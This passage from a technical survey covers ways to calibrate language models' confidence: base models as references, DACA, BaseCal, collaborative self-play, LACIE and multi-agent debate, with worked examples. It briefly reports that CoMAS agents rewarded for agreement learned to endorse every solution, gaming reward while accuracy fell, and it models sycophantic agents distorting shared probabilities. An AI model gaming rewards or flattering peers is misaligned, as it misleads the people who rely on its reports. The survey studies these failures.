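| Group B, bet with the reference | −0.51 | +0.50 |
| **Group B, total** | **−0.21** | **−0.21** |

The bettor loses 0.21 on every investment in group B but gains 0.39 on every one in group A, so the average profit is 0.09 whatever happens.

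Mutual calibration is related to two results from economics. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people share a prior (the same probabilities before they see any evidence), update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their final probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem (1982) extends this to markets, where people with a common prior can't all expect to gain from a trade just because they have seen different evidence. Mutual calibration means that the two sets of forecasts could have come from a common prior and different evidence. The method relies on the converse of the no-trade theorem, that a profitable bet exists whenever the forecasts could not have come from a common prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves several versions of this converse, in which either a common prior exists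 or there is a trade that everyone would accept.

The profit also measures how much the two models contradict each other. Their implied averages are ten percentage points apart, so their average calibration errors must add up to at least ten points. Kong and colleagues prove that, on yes/no questions with payments of at most 1 per bet, the largest guaranteed profit is between one and two times this minimum total error.

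A group of more than two forecasters may contain contradictions that don't show up in any pair, and a method with a single reference would miss them. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) gives an example with three people in which every pair passes the test for a common prior, but no common prior fits all three.

### Moving to the nearest compatible forecasts

Let $a$ and $b$ be the true shares of investments that double in groups A and B. If the reference is calibrated, they average 50%, so $a + b = 1$. The stronger model's forecasts, 0.1 and 0.7, add up to only 0.8. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.2 and 0.8, so the method changes the forecasts to 20% and 80%. This reduces the expected Brier score by

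$$\tfrac12\left[(0.1-a)^2 + (0.7-b)^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[(0.2-a)^2 + (0.8-b)^2\right] = 0.1(a+b) - 0.09.$$

With $a + b = 1$, the reduction is exactly 0.01, no matter how the successes divide between the groups. The corrected forecasts can still be far from the truth. If the true shares were 45% and 55%, both corrected forecasts would be off by 25 points, and ECE would be 0.25 both before and after the correction. The guarantee covers only the expected score, which would still improve by 0.01.

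The same procedure works for other proper scoring rules and for questions with several possible answers:

1. Run both models on unlabelled questions and count how often each pair of forecasts occurs.
2. Find every way of assigning outcome probabilities to those pairs that would make the reference calibrated. Each assignment implies a correct forecast for every report of the stronger model, and together these forecasts form the compatible set.
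3. If the stronger model's own forecasts are outside this set, find the closest ones inside it.
4. Save the result as a table that converts each original forecast into a corrected one. The reference isn't needed again.

"Closest" means having the smallest Bregman divergence for the scoring rule, which is the extra expected penalty for stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$. For the Brier score this is $(p-q)^2$, the squared distance. The log score has a different divergence, which would change the forecasts to about 18% and 82%.

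By the main theorem, a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the forecasters are not mutually calibrated. The guaranteed gain equals the average divergence between the old and new forecasts. In the example, the original forecasts, the corrected ones and the truth form a right triangle, so by Pythagoras the correction reduces the squared distance to the truth by the squared distance between the original and corrected forecasts. For other compatible sets and scoring rules, the gain can be larger than the average divergence but not smaller. If the forecasters are mutually calibrated, the stronger model's forecasts may already be right, in which case any change would worsen its expected score under a strictly proper rule.

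### Base models as references

Training a base model to follow instructions often makes it more accurate but overconfident, so the base model is a natural reference for its tuned version. Kong and colleagues tested this with three families of 8-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), MMLU-Redux (a corrected subset of MMLU) and CommonsenseQA. Their scoring rule was the reward of Damani and colleagues with its sign reversed, which scores both the chosen answer and its confidence.

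| ECE | Tuned model | Base model | Tuned model, corrected | Temperature scaling (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
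| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

With MMLU included, the correction reduced ECE by 45–87%. It can also change a model's answers, but accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The results were weakest for Llama, whose base model often had low confidence, probably because a low-confidence reference rules out few forecasts.

The results depend on how finely the method rounds confidence before counting pairs. For Llama on MMLU-Redux, ECE after correction was 0.20 with steps of 0.1, but 0.05 with steps of 0.002. Qwen did best with steps of 0.01, and its ECE was much worse (0.099) with finer ones. This is probably because almost every reference forecast occurs only once when the steps are very fine. Requiring calibration at each value then forces the probability for each question to equal the reference's forecast, which pulls the tuned model towards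 the base model even where the tuned model's forecast is better. Kong and colleagues used steps of 0.01 throughout. Choosing the best step for each model would require labels.

### Two other ways to use the base model

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DACA, a form of temperature scaling that uses the base model's probabilities in place of labels. DACA chooses the single temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

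Disagreements would distort the temperature because the base model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose there are two options, and the tuned model gives 90% to an option to which the base model gives 30%. A higher temperature can lower the 90% towards 50% but never below it, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this would make the tuned model underconfident everywhere. (Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but it can fail with more than two, for example if both models strongly favour the same two options in a different order.)

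Using only agreements can introduce bias. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions, and 70 are right. If the tuned model gives the same answer on 75 of the questions, and 65 of those answers are right, accuracy on the agreements is about 87%. The base model's 70% confidence is therefore too low for the questions the method uses.

Even so, DACA works well in practice. On MMLU, it reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than temperature scaling with the few labels available for each subject (0.097). The reference can also be the base version of a different model. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 0.212 to 0.070 on medical questions.

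DACA offers no worst-case guarantee, but in Kong and colleagues' own experiments it had a lower Brier score than their method in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and a lower ECE in five. This may be because their projection makes only the smallest change that removes the contradiction, while a temperature can also correct overconfidence that the contradiction doesn't prove. Another simple approach, which keeps the tuned model's answer and averages the two models' confidences, had a lower Brier score than the projection for all three model families on MMLU and MMLU-Redux. Averaging requires running the base model on every new question, but this provides information about each question that a fixed table cannot contain.

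*BaseCal* handles written answers as well as multiple choice. The tuned model writes an answer, and the base model calculates its own probability of writing each word. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. A second version reduces computation by training a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, so that only the base model's last layer has to run. Across three model families and five question sets, the average ECE was 0.16 for the first version and 0.19 for the second.

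The results behind these averages vary widely. For Llama 3.1, the full version reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ECE was still 0.30, down from 0.53. On MMLU, the full version had a lower ECE than DACA for all three model families. The version that needs less compute had an average ECE that barely changed on question sets it hadn't trained on, whereas the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.09.

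*DiCal* (2026) describes a later method that tries to correct for changes in a model's processing as well as its output. The method had an ECE of 0.029 for Llama 3.1 on MMLU, compared with 0.078 for DACA.

### When the reference is wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one forecaster is miscalibrated, but not which one. If only 40% of the investments double, the stronger model's average was right and the reference was wrong, so the correction to 20% and 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. The correction breaks even if 45% double, halfway between the two models' averages. The forecasts are the same whatever fraction doubles, so the method cannot detect whether the correction helps.

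An imperfect reference can still improve a tuned model's confidence estimates. Suppose the tuned model assigns 95% confidence to a set of questions and the reference assigns 80%. If the tuned model is right on 60% of them, both are overconfident, but lowering its confidence to 80% is an improvement. If it is right on 90%, the same change makes its estimates worse. Under the Brier score, such a change helps when the reference's confidence is closer than the tuned model's to the actual accuracy.

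For imperfect references, Kong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{improvement} \ge A - B\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

$A$ is the gain guaranteed with a calibrated reference, $B$ measures how far the correction moves the forecasts, and $\epsilon$ is the reference's average calibration error, summed over the possible answers. In the investment example, $A$ is 0.01, $B$ is about 0.14 and $\epsilon$ is twice the gap between 50% and the true share. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if the gap is less than 0.25 percentage points, although the actual break-even gap is 5 points. The bound is loose because the proof replaces a squared distance with the distance itself, which is much larger when errors are small. An earlier step in the proof could give a bound proportional to $\epsilon$ instead of its square root, which would put the break-even gap in this example at exactly 5 points.

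Whether base models are good enough references depends on how they answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from four families and found that nearly all base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step first. Kong and colleagues had their base models answer immediately, which is when the 2025 paper found good calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models it tested. This is a serious limitation because most leading models now reason before answering.

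Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample to check the choice of reference when there is no other evidence for it. In eight of their nine combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 200 labelled questions on average were enough to show that the base model had a lower ECE than the tuned model. The ninth, Ministral on CommonsenseQA, needed 750. This check shows which model is better calibrated, but both could still be poorly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.135, while the corrected model had an ECE of 0.057. The base model was probably underconfident there, so its errors partly cancelled the tuned model's overconfidence. A reference that was overconfident by the same amount would have helped much less.

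Shuffling the answer options and giving each the same probability produces a reference that is certain to be calibrated. Kong and colleagues tried this, and it barely helped. On MMLU-Redux, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.115 for Qwen and from 0.253 to 0.245 for Llama. Larger gains require a reference that predicts the answers better than chance, and we can only assume that such a reference is calibrated.

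The method can miss errors even when the reference is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the stronger model gives 10% for group A and 90% for group B, the reference always gives 50%, and the true shares are 40% and 60%. The stronger model is overconfident by 30 points in both groups, but its average forecast matches the reference's, so the method doesn't correct it. Changing the forecasts to 40% and 60% would improve the Brier score by 0.09, but the same change would worsen the score by 0.09 if the original forecasts were right.

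Shared errors are harder still to correct, because the reference is also wrong. If a base model and its tuned version both assign 90% confidence to a popular misconception, no contradiction reveals the error. A base model from another developer might be less likely to share the misconception, but if it contradicted the tuned model, someone would still need labels or other evidence to know which model to trust.

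## Cooperative training in which a group needs honest confidence to succeed

A learner may also come to report its confidence honestly because its partners rely on those reports. If several agents share a reward and know different things, the group does better when each member signals which of its answers deserve trust. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called collaborative self-play in *Don't lie to your friends* (2025).

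An agent called the asker passes a question to two helpers. Each helper can answer from memory or use a search tool first, and the two tools search different collections of documents. Each helper marks its reply as a plain answer or a hedge, and the asker then gives the group's final answer. The group receives a higher reward if this answer is correct, and a lower reward the more it searched.

The reward depends on known answers, so the scheme is outcome-supervised, but nobody annotates the confidence. The alternative is to supervise the helpers' actions directly, with examples of when to search, when to answer from memory and when to hedge. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that such examples are hard to construct because they have to reflect what the particular model knows. The examples would also go out of date whenever the model or its tool changed. A shared reward avoids this because the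 helpers learn from their own successes and failures when a search is worthwhile.

### The information-provision game

A two-player game shows why the shared reward can teach players to use honest confidence markers. Each player can search and answer plainly, guess and answer plainly, or guess and hedge. The asker prefers a plain answer to a hedged one and picks at random if both are plain or both are hedged. Both players receive the probability that the chosen answer is correct, minus a penalty for any searches.

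Suppose player 1 is right 80% of the time after a search and player 2 only 40%. Each is right 30% of the time when guessing, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05.

| Shared payoff | Player 2 searches | Player 2 guesses plainly | Player 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 searches** | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.75** |
| **Player 1 guesses plainly** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Player 1 hedges** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

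If both search, for example, the asker picks an answer at random, which is right 60% of the time, and the two searches carry a penalty of 0.10. Player 1 does best by searching whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply is to hedge, so this is the only Nash equilibrium. (Hedging after a search is a fourth option, but it never helps here.) Eisenstein and colleagues' theorem generalises the example by giving conditions under which the better-equipped player must search and the other must hedge. In equilibrium the plain answer is right 80% of the time and the hedged one 30%, so the marker has become informative without anyone annotating it.

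If the tools are almost equally good, the game has two equilibria (leaving aside those in which players choose at random), and training could settle on the worse one. With search accuracies of 0.8 and 0.75, the payoff is still 0.75 if player 1 searches and player 2 hedges. If the roles are reversed, the payoff is 0.70, but player 1 can't improve it alone. Searching as well would raise the accuracy of the chosen answer only to 77.5% and add a second search cost, reducing the payoff to 0.675. In this worse equilibrium, the plain marker would still point to the better reply, because the hedging player has only guessed, but not to the better-equipped player.

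More generally, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the search accuracies and $c$ the search cost. Starting from the reversed roles, player 1 gains from searching only if

$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} - 2c > a_2 - c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > 2c.$$

A cost of 0.05 therefore rules out the worse equilibrium only if the accuracies are more than ten points apart.

Players also learn only relative confidence from the game. If player 1's tool were right 45% of the time and player 2's were no better than guessing, player 1 would still search and answer plainly. A plain answer can therefore have an 80% chance of being right in one group and a 45% chance in another, so converting the marker into a probability requires counting how often marked answers are right.

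### What the experiment supports

Eisenstein and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on two sets of questions. BioASQ covers biomedicine, while PopQA covers people, places and works of varying fame, so a search tool that suits one is of little use for the other. The researchers measured both accuracy and how often the model searched. Accuracy alone would be a poor test of self-knowledge, because a helper could avoid many errors by searching every time.

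After training in the group, the model also used its tools better when working alone. It was better at selective prediction too, which means answering the questions it is likely to get right and holding back on the rest. The researchers also tested transfer on Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, two sets of factual questions not used in training. Transfer is important for a method that needs known answers, because it lets people train the model on questions they have already answered and use it on questions they haven't.

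Normally the helpers are anonymous, so the asker has to rely on what they write. In the most informative test, the researchers told the asker which helper was which, and the helpers' confidence became less well calibrated. The proposed mechanism predicts this, because an asker that can identify the biomedical helper can send it the biomedical questions and ignore the markers, so the group loses little if the markers are wrong. If calibration had improved merely because the model practised on many questions with known answers, naming the helpers should have made no difference. Some incentive to report confidence honestly would remain even with names, because a helper can be unsure of questions in its own subject.

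The same reasoning explains why helpers with identical knowledge have no incentive to be honest. Suppose that on half of the questions, one helper is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, and that these rates are swapped on the other half. An asker that picks a helper at random is right 60% of the time, while accurate markers raise this to 80%. If both helpers have the same chance of being right on every question, accurate markers don't help because the asker does equally well with either helper.

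Collaborative self-play has a serious limitation when helpers share errors. If both helpers give the same wrong answer, the group fails whether or not they hedge. The reward is based on the known answer and is low either way, so it doesn't train the helpers to hedge unless the asker is also rewarded for declining to answer. A helper therefore learns more about the errors its partner could have corrected than about the errors they share.

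### When a probability is worth more than an answer

A hedge is a very coarse form of confidence. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study what two agents gain by exchanging full probabilities instead of only their preferred actions. In their theoretical model the evidence is a row of random bits, each +1 or −1. With three bits, Alice sees $b_1$ and $b_3$, Bob sees $b_2$, and the probability that action 1 is correct is, for example,

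$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1, which makes $p$ 0.45, so action 0 is better. Alice speaks first and says 0.70, because the terms that involve Bob's bit average out to zero for her. Bob adds his bit and says 0.55. Alice infers Bob's bit from this number and arrives at 0.45. If they exchange only actions, Alice says 1, Bob still slightly favours 1 and repeats it, and Alice learns nothing about his bit. Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging probabilities combines all the evidence in this model, provided that each possible state of the evidence produces a different number. If the first term has more weight than the second, exchanging actions never conveys more than the first bit.

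In the three-bit example, the agents who exchange actions choose the worse action a quarter of the time. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because the evidence is nearly balanced in those cases. By the formula, they are right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for agents who exchange probabilities.

Biased probabilities can be worse than none. In a simple model of sycophancy, Bob gives his own view half its proper weight and adds Alice's view. He then states 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.725 instead of 0.55. Alice knows that an honest Bob could only have said 0.85 or 0.55 after her 0.70, so she takes the closer value, 0.85, and concludes that his bit was +1. She then states a probability of 0.95 for an action that is right 45% of the time.

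Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with pretrained language models that saw different parts of a maze. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking them to name a move. Results improved consistently after the researchers corrected the stated probabilities. The correction predicts the right action from the current speaker's report and the previous one. Fitting it requires examples where the right action is known, so this method also depends on labels.

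### Training for a listener, a debate or the next agent

Three other systems combine known answers with interaction between agents. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a speaker to sound as confident to a listener as it should. AlignVQA, from *Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025), trains models that answer questions about images and then has them debate. In MASCAL (Fan and colleagues), one agent passes its answer and confidence to the next.

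| System | What correct answers provide | What interaction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative self-play | A reward for the group's final answer | A choice between replies, which makes the markers matter |
| LACIE | A judgement of each answer by the speaker | A listener who accepts or rejects the answer |
| AlignVQA | The right option, used in two training losses | Arguments for and against each answer, then a vote |
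| MASCAL | Rewards and a loss for each agent's answer and confidence | A second agent that acts on the first one's confidence |

In LACIE, a speaker model gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model then decided whether to accept each response, with the answer blanked out so that it had to judge by the wording. Responses ranked highest if they were correct and accepted or wrong and rejected. Correct responses that the listener rejected ranked lower, and wrong ones that it accepted ranked last. The speaker then trained on pairs of these ranked responses.

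Unlike the group reward in self-play, this ranking favors hedging on an error that everyone shares, because a wrong answer that sounds doubtful always ranks above one that sounds certain. But that signal comes directly from the answer key. To measure the listener's contribution, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models to prefer correct answers without any listener. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's confidence was 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training on correctness alone and 0.74 with LACIE. The listener made much less difference for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where the AUROC was 0.71 without it and 0.72 with it.

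People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the LACIE model. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, five annotators accepted 17 wrong answers from it and 32 from the original Mistral model, a reduction of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of correct answers from each (30 and 31). Part of the improvement probably came from the LACIE model declining to answer more often. It declined to answer 25% of the questions in the automatic test, up from less than 1% for the original model.

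AlignVQA relies on labels even more heavily. It first trains four vision-language models on labeled questions, using a new loss called AlignCal and focal loss, a standard loss that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. The four models then answer a question independently, and other agents argue for and against the candidate answers and revise their own. The group's confidence is the average confidence of the agents that support the winning answer.

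| ECE | ScienceQA | VQA-RAD (radiology) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-calibrated single model, before training | 0.302 | 0.134 |
| Debate between untrained models | 0.270 | 0.146 |
| The same debate with temperature scaling | 0.268 | 0.117 |
| Debate after training with focal loss | 0.180 | 0.073 |
| Debate after training with focal loss and AlignCal | 0.055 | 0.098 |

Most of the improvement on ScienceQA came from the labelled training. After training with both losses, one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, already had an ECE of 0.058 on its own, so the debate added almost nothing there. The debate seemed to help on VQA-RAD, where the same model alone had an ECE of 0.137. However, focal loss without AlignCal gave a better result, as did another correction fitted to labelled data after the debate (0.041).

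AlignCal also has a theoretical weakness. It is a smoothed version of the average absolute distance between confidence and outcome, and that distance, unlike the Brier score, rewards overconfidence. The combined training may work because the focal loss discourages overconfidence.

MASCAL gives the clearest evidence that agents use the confidence they receive. The first agent trains on its own part of the task and is then frozen, so it gets no reward from the second agent's success. It learns to report honest confidence from marked answers alone. In collaborative self-play, by contrast, a helper learns to do so because the group needs honest confidence to succeed. MASCAL's second agent does learn from the interaction. During its training, Fan and colleagues hide the first agent's confidence and check which of the second agent's words become more or less likely. They then give those words more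 weight, which strengthens decisions that depend on the confidence.

On questions that require several searches, MASCAL was right 59.0% of the time. Two agents trained only to answer correctly, without passing on any confidence, scored 47.5%, below a single agent with the same kind of training (50.5%). Replacing the first agent's confidence with random numbers in the finished system lowered accuracy to 49.3%, and hiding it lowered accuracy to 50.0%. On mathematics problems, where the second agent could check the first one's solution for itself, hiding the confidence lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but random numbers lowered it by 5.6.

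Another test by Fan and colleagues is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The second agent read two reports, and its training, but not that of the agents reporting to it, left out the loss that trains the confidence number directly. Accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of agents that pass on no confidence. Fan and colleagues conclude that an uncalibrated signal can mislead the receiver, but the confidence the second agent received was still calibrated, so the fall must have another cause. Perhaps learning to judge its own answers also helps the second agent to answer.

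### Replacing the known answers

Without known answers, the simplest substitute for the group reward in the information-provision game would be a reward for agreement, minus a penalty for searching. Two copies of one model answering from memory will often agree, so they could score close to 1 while being right only 30% of the time. Searching would reduce the reward by 0.05 and make agreement less likely, so the helpers would learn to stop. The asker would then have no use for their markers, because both replies would be the same.

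*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a cooperative game without labels that has this problem. One player, the generator, is secretly told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list. The other, the discriminator, sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players get a perfect score by treating "Honolulu" as correct and "Nairobi" as incorrect. They get the same score if they swap the two, so both arrangements are Nash equilibria.

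Jacob and colleagues address this by penalising the players for moving far from the language model's initial probabilities. The penalty favours "Honolulu" if the model already leans towards it, but makes the error harder to correct if the model initially leans towards "Nairobi". The resulting method improved accuracy on several question sets.

In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train agents entirely on one another's judgements. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws, and a third uses the criticism to score the solution from 1 to 3. The solver's reward rises with the score and the critic's falls by the same amount, so they can't both gain when the critic praises everything. With four agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model, this training raised single-agent accuracy by 0.7–2.2 percentage points on seven tests.

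Xue and colleagues also tried removing the separate scorer. The solver's reward was then the share of evaluators that supported its solution, and evaluators received more reward for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to endorse every solution. Average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1.0, even as accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

The full version of CoMAS removes the incentive to endorse everything, but its scorer can still be wrong. If all the agents share a misconception, the scorer will probably give the false solution a 3, and a critic that correctly objects will earn nothing. CoMAS also wasn't designed to produce calibrated confidence, so its gains in accuracy don't show that the agents learned when to be less confident.

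Peer prediction or a majority vote could replace the scorer, but both calculate the reward only from the agents' replies, so neither would detect a falsehood that all the agents believe.

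## What exchanging answers does to accuracy and confidence

Voting uses only the agents' answers, not their reasons. If four agents make the same calculation error and a fifth avoids it, the right answer loses four to one, but a discussion could reverse the result. Discussion might also improve confidence estimates, since an agent that can't answer an objection has a reason to be less sure. The risk is conformity, in which agents adopt an answer because others gave it and so agree more often without knowing any more.

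Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After two or three rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer, so this form of debate needs no outside judge. Du and colleagues reported better results in arithmetic, strategic reasoning and factual accuracy.

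### Deliberating about confidence

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, extended the idea to confidence with a method called Collaborative Calibration:

1. Six agents, based on three different models, answer the question separately and give a confidence. Each uses a set approach, such as reasoning step by step or writing a program. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
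2. Six new agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, each receive one of these answers to defend. The more often the first agents gave an answer, the more defenders it gets.
3. The defenders write arguments and rate one another's, using a search tool to check doubtful claims.
4. Each defender reads one argument for its answer and one against, along with the ratings and the number of agents on each side. It then gives a final answer, explains whether its confidence should change, and states a new confidence.
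5. The majority decides the answer, and the average of the new confidences becomes the group's confidence.

Yang and colleagues' method uses labels, even though it involves no model training. They choose the approaches for the first step by testing them on questions with known answers.

Compared with six samples from GPT-3.5 alone, the group had a lower ECE on five of six sets of questions but a higher Brier score on four. On science questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.053 to 0.035 while the Brier score rose from 0.094 to 0.129. Since calibration improved, the group must have been either less accurate or worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

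The group also had two extra models and several tools, which could explain some of its advantage. In a cleaner comparison of the same group before and after deliberation on trivia questions, both ECE and the Brier score were lower afterwards. Still, some of the agents' explanations are worrying. One kept its confidence because "unanimous agreement" supported its answer, although the agents were copies of one model and had been told which answers to defend.

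### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, provide a simple mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. Whenever the agent reads an answer, including its own, it adds one to that answer's count. (Formally, the tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities.) If the correct answer has a count of $\alpha$ out of a total of $S$, and $c$ of the $n$ answers the agent reads are correct, its new belief in the correct answer is

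$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha + c}{S + n}.$$

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6. Every agent reads all five answers, of which three should be correct on average. The expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6, but the actual belief can change a lot in a single round.

| Correct answers among the five | Probability | New belief |
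|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. If that common value is $p$, the agent expects $np$ of the $n$ answers it reads to be correct, so its expected updated belief is $(pS + np)/(S + n) = p$.

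The debate does make agents agree more often. If every question starts from these counts and the debate continues for many rounds, the belief on each question settles at a random level, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around 0.6. Two agents agree on 52% of the questions before the debate and on about 58% in the long run, while each remains right on 60%. Estimating accuracy from agreement with the three-learner formula gives the correct 0.60 before the debate but about 0.70 after it. The extra agreement is not evidence of higher accuracy, because the debate added no information about the truth.

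In this example, one round of debate lowers the accuracy of the five agents' majority vote from 68.3% to 66.7%. Reading the same answers makes the agents' votes correlated, so the five votes are equivalent to 4.2 independent votes after one round and about 3.4 in the long run.

The result depends on the agents starting with equal beliefs and reading everyone's answers. Suppose one agent has counts of 4 and 1 (a belief of 0.8) and another has 2 and 3 (0.4). After one exchange, their expected beliefs are 0.74 and 0.46, so the average stays at 0.6. If the first agent had counts of 8 and 2, its belief would still start at 0.8 but would fall less, and the average would rise to 0.61. A group can therefore improve if the agents whose beliefs change least are usually right, but it gets worse if they are usually wrong.

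### Debate compared with a simple vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy for two small models when each copy reads all the other copies' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

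These averages make debate look worse than it was on most subjects, because much of the gap comes from two tests that require calculation. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate made Qwen 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the plain vote and Llama 1.4 points less accurate. The evidence suggests that debate has no reliable advantage over voting, but it doesn't show that voting is always better.

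The way researchers extract final answers can change which method scores higher. Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting on school mathematics problems, 75% to 67%, when they used the extraction rules of Du and colleagues. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate, 94% to 89%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

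The data only partly support the prediction that the agents' average accuracy stays level. In one controlled test, the agents went through a single round of debate five times, each time starting from the same answers to 126 formal logic questions. Average accuracy never changed by more than about two percentage points in the six reported cases. Over a full debate on the same questions, however, Qwen's average accuracy fell steadily from 49% to 40% in five rounds. The round-by-round figures also seem to start after the first exchange and therefore leave out the largest drop, because Qwen's first value for arithmetic is 54%, while single agents scored 81%.

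Debate can be improved without labels by having agents keep their answer when it matches the previous round's majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules raised Qwen's two-round average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Locking in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it raised accuracy to 83% after five rounds, but this requires knowing which answers are correct, so it only shows how much debate could gain.

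### Giving debate a direction

Debate improves beliefs on average only if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones, and confidence could give them that influence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change the tally so that high-confidence answers count more than low-confidence ones. They prove that expected belief in the correct answer then rises if confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

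If an agent in the earlier example reads three correct answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and two wrong ones with 0.5, its belief in the correct answer becomes (3 + 2.4) / (5 + 3.4) = 0.64. If the confidences are swapped, so that the correct answers have 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.8, it falls to (3 + 1.5) / (5 + 3.1) = 0.56. Confidence has to correlate with correctness among answers to the same question. An agent that gives high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones may have a good AUROC, but if every answer to a given question gets the same confidence, the correct one gains no extra influence. On a popular misconception, the wrong answers may well have higher confidence, and the debate would then increase belief in them.

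To get useful confidence, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the agents during training for correct answers and for confidence that matched correctness, so the method is outcome-supervised. The trained agents' debates were more accurate than a vote of the original models in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2–6.2 points. Some of this gain could come from the extra training alone. Among agents that all trained on known answers and started from diverse answers, those that also had the confidence reward did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but mostly by less than two points.

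An agent can also judge the arguments for itself instead of just counting answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, call this private critique, and represent it as $m$ extra counts that the agent adds after reading the discussion. Let $\delta$ be the number of those counts expected to go to the correct answer, minus the $mp$ that would go there if the critique merely repeated the agent's existing belief $p$. Then

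$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}.$$

If the critique in the example adds two counts, 1.6 of them for the correct answer, then $\delta$ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.63. With the same $\delta$, the next two rounds add only 0.02 each, because each new count matters less as the total grows. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated, which weakens the vote. These two effects could explain why debates often help in the first round or two but not after that.

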